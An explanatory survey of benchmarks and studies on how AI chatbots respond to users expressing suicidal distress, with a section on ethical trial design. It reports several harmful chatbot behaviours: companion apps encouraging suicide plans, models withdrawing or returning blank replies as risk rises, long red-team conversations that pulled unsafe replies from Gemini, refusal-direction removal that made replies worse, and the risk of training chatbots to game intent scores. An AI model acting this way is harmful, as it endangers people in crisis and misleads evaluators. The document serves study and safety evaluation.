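*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed of these tests. It evaluated 25 models for Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 English conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress. The user sends one message in 299 of them and three in nearly all the rest. These messages are fixed, so they stay the same however the model replies.

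For each conversation, a clinician also decided what a good final reply would include, starting from a language model's draft and rewriting most of it. This produced 6,901 criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 20. Three language models vote on whether a reply meets each one. Their votes matched clinicians' judgments slightly better than clinicians matched each other's. The score is then:

score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

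Suppose a reply to Dana's first message were graded on whether it gives the 988 number (20 points), asks whether she is about to act (15), suggests something to get her through the next few minutes (12) and avoids blaming her (3). A reply that lacked only the suggestion would score 38 out of 50, or 76%.

The median model scored 71.4% and met every criterion in only 2.3% of conversations. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%. Replies that the clinicians prepared as examples scored 98.7%, which shows that a reply can meet nearly all the criteria. But the clinicians could see the criteria as they worked, so their score doesn't show how well a clinician would do in a live chat.

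### Models avoid harm better than they calm people

The criteria fall into seven groups, and the models did much better on some than on others.

| What the criteria ask for | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid shaming or lecturing the user | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show empathy | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognize the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
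| Offer steps that could reduce distress (de-escalation) | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Explain that the chatbot is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The last row matters less than it seems to. The drafting model put a criterion about disclaimers in every draft, so nearly every conversation has one, but the clinicians gave these criteria little weight.

The de-escalation score is more worrying. Of all the measures in these tests, it comes closest to showing whether a model helps someone get through the next ten minutes, and the median model met fewer than half of the criteria by weight. Several models scored above 85% for empathy but below 50% for de-escalation. As the Fort Carson trial suggested, a kind reply that gives Dana nothing to do may not help her much. The best model scored 74.6%, so current technology can do better, but the score measures only whether a reply offers a calming step, not whether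 the step would work.

Models also scored about the same on average whether the user was planning self-harm (70.0%) or already acting (71.9%). Each conversation has its own criteria, so the averages aren't perfectly comparable, but they don't suggest that models handle the most dangerous moments especially well.

A high-scoring reply may even be too long for the first minutes of a crisis. Longer replies tended to score higher because they had room to meet more criteria. Muse Spark 1.2's replies had a median length of 747 words, compared with 320 for a typical model. Dana would need about three minutes to read 747 words at an ordinary speed, and she might not get to the phone number. When Rein and colleagues adjusted the scores for length, Muse Spark 1.2 fell from first place to seventh. They warn that this adjustment may be too harsh, because a crisis line's number or a safety plan also adds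 words.

Mpathic, a Seattle company that tests AI systems with clinicians, found a similar imbalance in six models. GeekWire reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harm, but that evaluators thought it wasn't always proactive enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score for suicide risk.

### Recognizing a crisis without giving every resource

Rein and colleagues also examined the 36,337 scored conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognizing the user's distress. In 12,824 of these (35.3%), the final reply left out at least one resource that the clinician had asked for, such as a particular crisis service or safety step. The rate was 15.9% for Muse Spark 1.2 and 69.6% for the weakest model.

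In most of the 35.3%, the model gave guidance that was incomplete or too general, such as advice to see a professional when the clinician wanted a specific service. The researchers examined 200 of the incomplete conversations and found that in 94.5% the model had encouraged the user to contact some person or service. In 77.0% it had named a crisis line or the emergency services. Only 5.5% offered no route to human help. If the sample is typical, that is about 2% of all the conversations in which a model recognized the crisis.

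DistressBench scores only the final reply, so these figures depend on when the model makes a referral. In about a fifth of the sampled conversations with several messages, the model had suggested a source of help earlier but left it out of the final reply. If Dana closed the app after the first reply, an early referral would be the only one she saw. If she stayed but didn't want to call, she would need a second offer. Because early referrals don't count towards the score, DistressBench can't show whether models refer people soon enough.

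A second test found an even larger weakness in referrals. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation developed at the mental health company Spring Health. One language model plays 100 invented users with different levels of suicide risk, and another judges the conversations by answering mostly yes-or-no questions. Bentley and another group, including Ursula Whiteside, used it to test ten general-purpose models. According to Rein and colleagues, the models were best at detecting risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding users to human care.

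The VERA-MH scores below 30 for human care are far lower than the 70.3% that the median model scored for resources on DistressBench. Much of the gap probably comes from the scoring. VERA-MH gives a conversation its top rating for human care only if none of the questions on that subject reveals a fault, whereas DistressBench gives partial credit. A score below 30 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of users were left without a referral. On both tests, though, models recognize risk better than they connect people with help.

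Real products may also refer people more reliably than these scores suggest. Both tests score only the text of the model's replies, so Claude's crisis banner and Gemini's one-touch panel would not count.

Models seem able to give better referrals than they do. Rein and colleagues showed 22 models one of their own replies beside a clinician's reply that met a criterion theirs had missed. The models usually preferred their own reply when they weren't shown the criterion, but when told it, they could nearly always identify the reply that met it. Cases in which a model could apply the criterion but didn't prefer the reply that met it made up 85% of the weight of the missed criteria.

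When the missing item was a resource, 39.4% of the models' explanations were arguments for leaving it out. The clinicians may have better judgment, but the experiment can't prove it. A company that wants fuller referrals would probably have to change what its model treats as a good answer, because teaching it more crisis-line numbers wouldn't be enough.

### Pulling back as warning signs build up

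A model can also fail by ending a conversation too readily. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) studied this by having 43 American therapists and trainees play five fictional clients. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, one per message, in an order that differed between clients. The risk factors included hopelessness, a stressful event and a past suicide attempt. The participants put each message into their own words.

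After every reply, the therapist recorded whether the model had named the risk, shown empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, given a specific resource and invited the client to keep talking. Across 829 replies, the model became less likely to invite the client to keep talking as the client disclosed more risk factors, and it often failed to name the risk.

If Dana's chatbot behaved this way, it might ask how she was feeling when she mentioned her job and sleep, then stop asking as she revealed more reasons for concern. Sentio, the therapist-training university that helped run the study, calls withdrawal a failure that is "much harder to see than a headline-generating harm" in its summary, *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk*.

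The study can't show whether the model withdrew because of the rising risk, the length of the conversation or both. Each message added one risk factor, so the conversations with the most risk factors were also the longest. The researchers also tested only one model, OLMo-2-32b, which performs about as well on academic tests as GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model. Current commercial models may behave differently.

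In an earlier comparison of six models, Sentio University's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* found that only Claude and Grok 3 consistently invited the user to keep talking. The other four rarely or never did. The university thought that continuing the conversation might allow time for a person to respond, but that stopping and firmly directing the user to human help might be more responsible for a system that can't ensure anyone's safety.

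Stopping without directing the user anywhere is harder to defend. In DistressBench, Claude Fable 5 returned a blank final reply in up to 7.5% of attempts. A blank reply cuts the user off without giving them the crisis line's number. Blanks were most common when the user was becoming agitated (34.2% of conversations in the "escalation pattern" category) and rare when the user was planning suicide (0.8%). They probably came from a filter around the model. Rein and colleagues used a developer connection and couldn't tell who had set the filter, so people using Claude's app may never encounter it. The newer Claude Fable 5.1 returned blanks in 1.7% of attempts.

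### Refusing less doesn't make replies safer

If models withdraw too easily, an obvious remedy is to make them refuse less. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight models using social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Another model checked the replies for 29 possible problems, including ignoring the person's distress, agreeing with harmful beliefs and giving inaccurate information.

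Only a few of the models refused often, but on posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, the share of replies with at least one problem ranged from 17.8% to 63.9% across the models. The researchers then gave the models labels describing the suicidal themes in each post. Refusals fell, but the replies didn't improve, and for four of the eight models they got worse. With the labels, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, went from refusing 12.9% of the Reddit posts to refusing 1.2%, while the share of its replies with a problem rose from 55.5% to 71.8%.

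A protocol written with clinicians worked much better. Its instructions were to acknowledge the disclosure, check whether the person was safe and help them find suitable support. The protocol significantly reduced problems in 22 of 24 comparisons. When the models received both the protocol and the labels, only 1.9% to 3.3% of replies to the Reddit posts had a problem.

The team also looked inside some of the models to learn why they refused. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for ordinary harmful requests and for harmless ones, leaving out anything about suicide, and subtracted one average from the other:

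refusal direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

The result is a pattern that grows stronger when a model is likely to refuse. It also helped predict which suicidal disclosures the models would refuse. The same internal process may therefore contribute to refusing a dangerous request and to turning away someone who says they want to die.

The researchers removed this pattern from Llama-3.1-8B while it wrote replies to a set of Reddit posts chosen to include many it had refused to answer. Refusals fell from 34.0% to 0.3%, but the share of replies with a problem rose from 48.2% to 71.9%. The model also became less likely to mention suicide or self-harm directly.

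In another small model, Phi-4-mini, the team kept the clinicians' protocol but reversed its effect on the refusal pattern. Refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of replies had a problem, compared with 44.7% without the protocol. Most of the protocol's benefit therefore came from something other than fewer refusals.

These results support keeping a conversation open only if the model has good instructions for what to do next. Ni and Yang's concern about abrupt refusals may be justified, but a company that only suppressed refusals could produce worse answers instead. The improvement could be smaller in a commercial chatbot because most of the models were small, each post was a single message, and the same team helped write the protocol and adapted the list of problems.

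### Companion apps and the change from thoughts to plans

Companion apps are chatbots designed to act as a friend, partner or character. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) compared them with general-purpose chatbots. The team worked mainly at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. A language model played six people of different ages, each in two versions. One version had suicidal thoughts but no specific plan, and the other had an explicit plan. Each of the eight chatbots tested had 120 conversations of 20 turns.

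Another language model marked any harmful behaviors in each reply, such as validating a harmful belief, taking the place of professional care or encouraging the person to act. A single reply could receive several marks. The table shows the share of conversations with at least five.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviors |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
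| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Character.AI's "Therapist" did worst, so a clinical name is no sign that a chatbot is safe. Even the two safest systems showed at least one harmful behavior in nearly half of their conversations.

When the user had a plan, GPT-5.5 did better and Grok 4.3 did worse. The share of conversations in the table fell from 23.3% to 10.0% for GPT-5.5 and rose from 65.0% to 100% for Grok 4.3. Claude Sonnet 5 fully recognized the risk in every conversation about suicidal thoughts, but in only 76.7% of those about a plan. The companion apps more often glorified suicide, encouraged the plan or gave dangerous information when the user had a plan.

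Recognizing the risk didn't keep replies safe. Grok 4.3 recognized it in 85.0% of all its conversations but still had one of the highest rates of harm. The companion apps often listened without judgment but rarely referred users to crisis help (5.4%, compared with 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots). This fits Zuromski and colleagues' warning that a warm reply can seem better than it is.

Whether a chatbot should keep talking to Dana may therefore depend on which one she is using. If it behaved like those at the top of the table, giving her the 988 number and ending the conversation would probably be safer than sending twenty more replies. The case for continuing is much stronger with GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5, though the judge was an OpenAI model and the researchers didn't compare its ratings with those of a judge from another company.

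### Whether replies get worse over a long conversation

OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. Outside tests also suggest this, but they haven't established how quickly it happens. Mpathic found that models mostly avoided dangerous answers to messages about suicide but struggled when signs of risk were subtle or developed over a long conversation, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

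On DistressBench, models averaged 74.2% when the user sent one message and 68.5% when the user sent several. The longer conversations may have been harder or had more demanding criteria, so the drop doesn't prove that the models got worse as a conversation went on.

Rein and colleagues tried to measure the change directly by asking three clinicians to rate each reply as safe, ambiguous or unsafe. The clinicians agreed barely more often than chance, and the researchers dropped the measure. The same clinicians had agreed fairly well on whether a final reply met specific criteria, so the difficulty was in judging the overall safety of a single reply mid-conversation.

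The team also published 20 much longer conversations, each with about 40 exchanges, in which testers tried to draw bad replies from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. They succeeded in 18. The most common failure was going along with the user during a crisis when the model should have intervened. These conversations show that a model can fail under sustained pressure, but not how often it would fail with someone like Dana, who isn't trying to make it fail.

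Good replies to single messages are weak evidence that a chatbot will respond safely over an hour-long conversation. *Introducing CARE*, by the journaling-app company Rosebud, reports that Grok 4.7 had no critical failures in 50 replies to five single-message scenarios. In the Singapore test, its predecessor, Grok 4.3, had at least five harmful behaviors in every 20-turn conversation about a suicide plan. Grok 4.7 may be safer, but replies to five opening messages can't show that. Newer models don't always do better on Rosebud's test. GPT-6 Astra failed critically in 18% of its replies, compared with 4% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

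This is the most serious evidence against staying with a user until the peak passes. If a severe state often lasts one to three hours, a chatbot may have to give good replies for far longer than the three messages in a typical DistressBench conversation. Someone who prefers a hard stop can reasonably ask for evidence that a chatbot can do this before it is allowed to try. A company could reduce the risk by having the chatbot follow a fixed protocol and repeat the offer of human help, although none of these tests measures how well that works over several hours.

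### An audit of real conversations

Most tests use invented users, and Stamatis and Hull (2026) point out that nobody knows how closely these users' messages resemble what real people write. Working for Slingshot, which makes the chatbot Ash, they repeated four published safety tests on Ash and a leading general-purpose model, then audited more than 20,000 real conversations with Ash. MindSite News reported that Ash and three versions of ChatGPT all recognized the risk in direct questions about suicide and directed users to crisis resources.

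Clinicians approved of nearly all of Ash's replies in the high-risk conversations that its classifier had missed, but Slingshot, the company that makes Ash, ran the audit. Ash is designed for mental health support, and people who choose such an app may state their distress more plainly than people who use a chatbot for work emails. An appropriate reply also doesn't show whether the user called anyone afterwards.

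### What the tests assume about a good reply

Some of these tests can't settle whether a chatbot should refer the user at once or keep talking, because their scoring already favors talking. DistressBench rewards calming steps and empathy, and its designers say that refusing is not the right behavior in a crisis. The therapists in the study by Judd and colleagues treated an invitation to keep talking as part of a good reply. A chatbot that referred Dana to 988 and ended the conversation would lose marks on both tests, even if she called at once and the counselor helped her.

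The Singapore test's scoring could also cause a problem the other way. The test counts taking the place of professional care as harmful, but two of the six experts who reviewed its definitions disagreed with that definition. If a chatbot helps Dana through ten minutes while she refuses to call, one expert might consider it useful support and another a substitute for care.

For referrals, the evidence favors combining the model's replies with a fixed panel that shows the crisis line's number. Models often leave out part of what clinicians want, and sometimes drop a referral they made earlier. With the panel keeping the number on the screen, the model could concentrate on asking about danger, calming the user and finding out what stops them from calling.

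The tests offer less support to people who want the chatbot to involve someone the user knows. VERA-MH's low scores suggest that models do too little to guide people towards human care, but its definition of human care includes professional services. None of the published scores shows how often a model would help Dana write to her sister, wait for an answer and suggest a neighbor if her sister didn't reply.

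We also learn little from these tests about how models would act weeks before a crisis. Mpathic's finding about subtle signs is a reason to doubt that current models would have noticed the signs in Dana's earlier messages. But VERA-MH starts every conversation with no memory of earlier ones, and DistressBench usually gives the model only one to three messages. A model could do well on both and still fail to ask about suicide when Dana first wrote that her sister would be better off without her.

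## Evaluating crisis responses ethically

Tests like DistressBench can measure whether a chatbot's reply meets clinicians' standards, but not whether it helps anyone through a crisis. Researchers eventually have to study suicidal people to learn that, and some of those people may attempt suicide during the study. Researchers can first learn a good deal from methods that put no suicidal person at risk, and they should use riskier methods only for questions the safer ones can't answer.

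### Scripted cases

In a scripted case, researchers write the user's messages in advance, send them to a chatbot and grade the replies. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) used this method to study repeated referrals. The researchers ran 150 conversations with each of 17 chatbots. Each conversation began with a message expressing passive suicidal thoughts, active suicidal thoughts or suicidal intent. Whenever the chatbot suggested outside help, the researchers sent a standard refusal, up to ten times, and then changed the subject.

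All 2,550 conversations included a referral, almost always in the first reply, so a test of only the first reply would have found little difference between the chatbots. Those that stopped recommending help after fewer refusals more often presented themselves as the user's support (a correlation of −0.80). But persistence isn't necessarily effective. The scripted user refuses the tenth offer however well the chatbot has dealt with their fears, whereas Dana might accept the third offer if the chatbot had asked what worried her, or close the app after the second if it had only repeated the number.

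Fixed messages can't show whether a chatbot's reply calmed the user, because a clinician wrote them before the reply existed. If Dana's second message in a script is "I can't stop thinking about it," she sends it whether the chatbot has just helped her breathe slowly or lectured her. Her distress in that message is therefore not evidence of the reply's effect. Rein and colleagues checked in a sample of DistressBench conversations that the fixed messages still made sense after different models' replies. That keeps a conversation coherent, but the user still can't react to what the chatbot wrote.

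Scripted tests can therefore show whether a chatbot suggests a short delay, offers to help contact someone or gives the right crisis line, but not whether the user waits, contacts anyone or calls. Most also test a model through a developer connection, without the app's banners and other safeguards. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes, and a company should do the same before it relies on scores from only one.

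### Whether the graders agree

Scripted tests also need reliable graders. Rein and colleagues compared three language models' grades with 2,908 judgments from three clinicians, who assessed whether replies to 75 DistressBench tasks met each criterion. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.73 between the models' majority vote and individual clinicians, and 0.64 between clinicians. A majority vote reduces the effect of individual errors, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the models have better clinical judgment.

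Another set of three models ranked the 25 chatbots in almost the same order but scored them about 4.5 percentage points lower on average. DistressBench's rankings are therefore more trustworthy than its exact scores.

There is much less evidence that a high score means a good reply. Graders can agree that a reply contains a breathing exercise without knowing whether the exercise helps. The clinicians also said whether they would send each final reply to a user. By their own grading, the replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, compared with 58.2% for those they wouldn't. The gap is small, and the clinicians barely agreed on which replies they would send.

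### Simulated users

Language models can play simulated users who respond to what the chatbot writes, so researchers can test whether the chatbot adapts when someone refuses a call, reveals a plan or becomes angry. Belli and colleagues chose this method for VERA-MH because scripts can't respond. They didn't use people to play the users because doing so is expensive, is hard to repeat at scale and raises its own ethical questions.

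Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, evaluated an early version of VERA-MH, a chatbot safety test developed by Spring Health, using 90 simulated conversations. Three clinicians from a pool of six rated the safety of each conversation. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, and a language model's agreement with their majority view was 0.81. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained together, so outside clinicians might agree less. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm."

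The clinicians were less impressed by the simulated users. On a five-point scale, they gave the users a median of 4 for how realistically they presented mental health problems, but only 3 for how realistically they communicated. The researchers had told each simulated user how openly to disclose suicidal thoughts, and the clinicians' ratings of openness matched that instruction only 36.5% of the time. This matters because people who say little are the hardest to recognize as at risk. The developers have since tried to make the simulated users less repetitive and increased the number of profiles from 10 to 100.

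A simulated user may say that it feels calmer, but this reflects its instructions more than how a real person in crisis would feel. In early versions of VERA-MH, the simulated users thanked the chatbot profusely. After the developers told them to leave if they expected no more useful information, many ended the conversation in apparent frustration. Researchers could therefore make the same chatbot look soothing or irritating by changing one line of the simulated user's instructions. Tests with simulated users can reveal dangerous replies and missed chances to refer someone to help, but they can't measure whether a chatbot reduces suicidal intent, because simulated users have none.

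### Clinicians in the user's role

Clinicians who play the user can draw on patients they have known. If the chatbot suggests calling a sister, they might reply "we haven't spoken since Christmas" and see whether it suggests someone else. They can also say when a reply felt cold or pushy. This makes role-play a good way to test how a chatbot helps someone contact another person, though it doesn't show whether that person would answer. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026) used both artificial users and clinical experts to evaluate a chatbot. This combination is sensible because simulations are easy to repeat and experts can notice problems that simulations miss.

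The risk falls on the people writing the conversations, because spending hours writing as someone who wants to die can be distressing, particularly for anyone who has lost a patient or relative to suicide. The clinicians and counselors who wrote DistressBench's conversations learned about the subject before agreeing to take part, could return a task without penalty and had access to support. This method can't show whether a reply delays a suicide attempt either, because a clinician who feels calmer at the end of a role-play was never in Dana's position.

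### Past conversations

Records of real conversations show how people in crisis actually write. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes in full Slingshot's audit of its chatbot Ash. One user in the audit had invented a private code for suicidal thoughts and levels of danger, and Ash's safety classifier missed later messages written only in that code. A research team would be unlikely to think of such a case.

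The records can also show whether a referral appeared, how long the user stayed and whether they later wrote that they had called someone, but they show much less about what happened after the last message. If Dana stops replying at 1:20, she may have called 988, fallen asleep or attempted suicide. Simply comparing users who received referrals with those who didn't is also misleading, because people in more danger probably receive more referrals. Referrals could therefore seem harmful even if they help.

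The audit found three conversations in which Ash had failed to give crisis resources, all involving self-harm without confirmed suicidal intent. MindSite News pointed out that the language model that chose conversations for review could have missed others. To estimate how often it did, clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations without knowing how the model had judged them. They found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six.

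From that sample, the researchers estimated that Ash fails to give needed resources in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But in most conversations, the user is not at risk. Ash gave resources in all six of the sampled conversations where the user was at risk, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 46% in such conversations. Estimating that rate precisely would require reviewing far more of them.

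Reading old conversations can expose people's secrets, even though it can't change what happened to them. Removing names isn't enough if a friend could recognize the person from a story or an unusual phrase. A company could let outside researchers analyze the records on its own secure system and publish only counts and invented examples. It should also tell users about this research and let them opt out.

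### Following people who agree

Researchers have to ask users what happened after the conversation. When users are not in crisis, researchers could invite them to agree to answer a few short questions after any future crisis and to let the team check on them the next day. *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on chatbots' replies and calls for this kind of follow-up over the short and long term.

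Phone-survey studies suggest that many people would take part. *Don't Miss the Moment* (2022) reviewed 23 studies in which people repeatedly answered questions about suicidal thoughts during daily life. In the typical study, 77% of those invited agreed to join, and participants answered 70% of the surveys. An anonymous online study with no personal contact had the highest dropout rate, 40%, and its setup is probably the closest to how people use chatbots.

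Researchers could follow up to learn whether Dana reached her sister, used the crisis line or later attempted suicide. But suicidal intent often falls by itself, so they would need a comparison group to tell whether the chatbot affected what happened.

### Randomly assigning acceptable replies

A randomized trial assigns each person one of two replies by chance, so any large difference in outcomes probably comes from the replies. Of these methods, only a randomized trial can reliably show whether one reply causes more delay, more contact with other people or more calls to a crisis line than another. But it also makes a suicidal person's care depend partly on chance.

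Ethicists usually defend such trials by appealing to equipoise, which means that informed experts are uncertain which option is better. Whether a chatbot should keep talking after it gives the crisis line number meets this standard, because clinicians disagree and the evidence is thin. Experts agree that the chatbot should give the number, so every group should receive it. It would also be unfair to assign anyone to a long conversation with a chatbot that often gives harmful replies. It would be sensible to have independent clinicians and people who have survived a suicidal crisis review both replies, and to drop any reply that several of them consider unsafe.

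A company may prefer to avoid the controversy of a trial by giving every user the new reply it thinks is best. The company would then learn little, because it would have no comparison group. If the new reply is worse, a trial would harm fewer people and be more likely to reveal the problem.

What a trial can show depends on its control group. Trials of therapy chatbots sometimes use a waiting list as the control, but people in a crisis cannot wait for help. The control group should get the chatbot's current reply, as long as reviewers consider it acceptable. If the chatbot talked with one group for an hour and cut the other off, a difference in outcomes could come from the company, the advice or the distraction. A trial would be more informative if both groups got the same crisis line number and the same conversation, except that the chatbot offered only one group help writing to a friend.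 *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (Druart, Faria and colleagues, 2026) is a published plan to review how chatbot trials choose their control groups.

*Development and evaluation of LLM-based suicide intervention chatbot* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes using prompts to adapt GPT-4 for people with suicidal thoughts. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a mental health chatbot with a procedure for detecting users' suicide risk and bringing in human staff. According to CrisisTalk, Therabot, another mental health chatbot, lets users keep talking during a high-risk chat while it tries to provide crisis help. Each project had to choose what its chatbot would do in a crisis. A later trial that randomly assigned people to different choices could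 show which works better.

### What to measure, and when

Most severe suicidal states last longer than ten minutes, many end within a few hours, and suicidal desire can stay high into the next day. One measurement can't cover all of that, so a trial should take several.

| Time after the first message | What to measure | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Intent "right now," from 0 to 10; whether the person has moved away from anything they might use | A person may give a low number to end the questions |
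| 1 hour | Intent; whether someone has answered their call or message, or is with them | A sent message may go unanswered |
| Next day | Intent and desire; distance from means; whether anyone else knows about the crisis | People who feel worse may not reply |
| 1, 6 and 12 months | Suicide attempts and deaths | Health records miss attempts that never lead to medical care |

The ten-minute questions should be few, because Dana shouldn't have to fill in a questionnaire while she is trying to stay alive. Each question should also be useful beyond the research. For example, asking how strong her intent is helps the chatbot decide what to write next.

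### Why attempts require such large trials

Fortunately, suicide attempts are uncommon even among many groups at risk, but this makes them hard to study. Suppose that 1.0% of people who get the usual reply attempt suicide during the follow-up period, and that a better reply would lower this to 0.8%. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80% power. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of people needed in each group is

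n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.010 and p₂ is 0.008, which gives about 35,000 people per group, or 70,000 in all. The researchers would expect about 350 attempts in one group and 280 in the other.

Now suppose that they measure intent instead, on a scale from 0 to 10. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 3 and the better reply lowers the average by half a point, the number needed in each group is

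n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² ÷ 0.5²

That is about 565 people per group, roughly one-sixtieth as many.

Both figures assume that everyone answers. If 59% of participants didn't, as in Koko's referral trial, the study of intent would need about 1,380 people per group to collect 565 answers. Even then, the result could be wrong if people who had attempted suicide were less likely to answer.

A trial that measures suicide attempts could be smaller if it recruited people at higher risk. If 3% of the control group attempted suicide and the better reply again prevented a fifth of those attempts, about 11,500 people per group would be enough. The largest companies could recruit either number. Each week, 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal planning or intent on ChatGPT. If 1% of them agreed to join, and they were different people each week, OpenAI could recruit 70,000 in about six weeks. Learning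 which of them later attempted suicide would be much harder, because researchers would have to keep in touch with them or match them to health records, and many people use chatbots partly because they want privacy.

### The danger of the easier measure

If researchers and companies measure intent only ten minutes after a reply, they may favor replies that comfort someone briefly over replies that lead to lasting help. Imagine that one reply draws Dana into a comforting conversation. Her intent falls from 9 to 7 within ten minutes, but she contacts nobody, and the next night she is alone at 9 again. Another reply helps her write to her sister. Sending the message frightens her, so her intent is still 9 ten minutes later, but her sister arrives at two o'clock and takes her to a doctor the next day.

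A trial large enough to measure intent can still be too small to rule out serious harm. With 565 people per group and a 1% attempt rate, researchers would expect only five or six attempts in each group. They would need about 2,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of that rate. In the Fort Carson trial, talking about reasons for living was associated with more hope, but there was no evidence of fewer attempts.

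The problem would get worse if a company trained its chatbot to lower the score. The chatbot might learn to steer people towards saying they felt better, or to avoid anything uncomfortable, such as asking them to call someone. A trial should therefore count a reply as better only if it lowers intent without reducing contact with other people. If several companies used the same measures, researchers could combine their results until they had enough people to study attempts.

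### Whether asking about suicide causes harm

Most of these studies would ask people about suicide, often more than once. In a 2015 survey described in *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*, 65% of ethics committee members were concerned that suicide research might increase participants' risk.

The evidence suggests that exposing research participants to questions or content about suicide doesn't generally increase suicidal thoughts. *Longitudinal studies support the safety and ethics of virtual reality suicide*, which defends a more intense laboratory method, summarizes two meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of earlier research. One found that research procedures had no significant effect on suicidal thoughts or distress. The other found that exposure to suicide-related content slightly reduced suicidal thoughts and the likelihood of suicidal behavior.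 *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* describes a randomized trial of school screening by Gould's team, in which students who had answered questions about suicide were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts than students who hadn't.

Asking about suicidal thoughts frequently also seems safe on average. One study in *Don't Miss the Moment* compared two weeks of phone surveys with and without these questions, and found no difference in suicidal thoughts, self-harm or attempts. But in a study of 237 adults with current suicidal thoughts, 9% said the surveys were sometimes distressing or brought on bad thoughts, while 3% said taking part had reduced their suicidal thoughts and urges. A participant should be able to skip a question or leave the study without losing the chatbot's help.

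These results support asking Dana about her intent. They don't show that an hour with a chatbot is safe, because most of the research tested questions and fairly mild materials rather than a program that gives advice during a crisis.

### The dispute over Koko

In January 2023, Koko co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that the service had used OpenAI's GPT-3 to provide mental health support to about 4,000 people. Gizmodo reported that users replying to someone's post could have the AI draft the message, then edit, send or reject it. The project involved about 30,000 messages. According to Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023), Morris said that people had rated messages composed by AI and supervised by humans significantly higher than other messages.

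Many readers took Morris's posts to mean that people in distress had unknowingly received messages from a machine. Morris called this a misunderstanding and told Gizmodo that Koko had explained the feature when people joined and labeled each message "written in collaboration with Koko Bot." *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* (2023) reports that he also argued consent wasn't necessary because users had accepted the standard user agreement.

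If the labels appeared as Morris described, readers could learn that AI had helped write a message, which answers the charge of secrecy. But a label doesn't give them a choice about taking part in an experiment. Accepting general terms to get support isn't a real choice either, because someone who needs help may agree to anything to get it.

Koko's evidence was also limited to how people rated the messages. A high rating shows that the person welcomed the message, but not whether they were safer that night. To avoid the same dispute, a chatbot company should have an independent committee review its study, and should publish the study plan before anyone takes part.

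### Consent before a crisis

Dana can't properly consent to an experiment at 1:10 a.m. She may be unable to take in the details, and she may think the chatbot will stop talking to her if she says no. A company could ask her months earlier, on an ordinary day, whether it may test two acceptable crisis replies if she ever needs one. It could remind her from time to time that she agreed and let her withdraw with one tap.

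This would leave out people who never expect to become suicidal and people who don't want anyone to know that they might, so the results might not apply to them. An ethics committee can sometimes waive consent for research with very little risk. A waiver might be reasonable for a study of whether a short reply should begin or end with the crisis line's number, but it would be much harder to justify for a comparison between a hard stop and an hour of conversation.

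For *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies* (2020), Nock, Kleiman and colleagues asked a panel of researchers, clinicians, lawyers and people who had been suicidal what participants in phone-survey studies should know. Everyone who answered agreed that participants should know that the study can't be relied on to keep them alive, that an answer may lead the team to contact someone, and who can see their data. Most also thought the consent form should say how often anyone would read the answers and that a worrying answer wouldn't automatically put someone in hospital.

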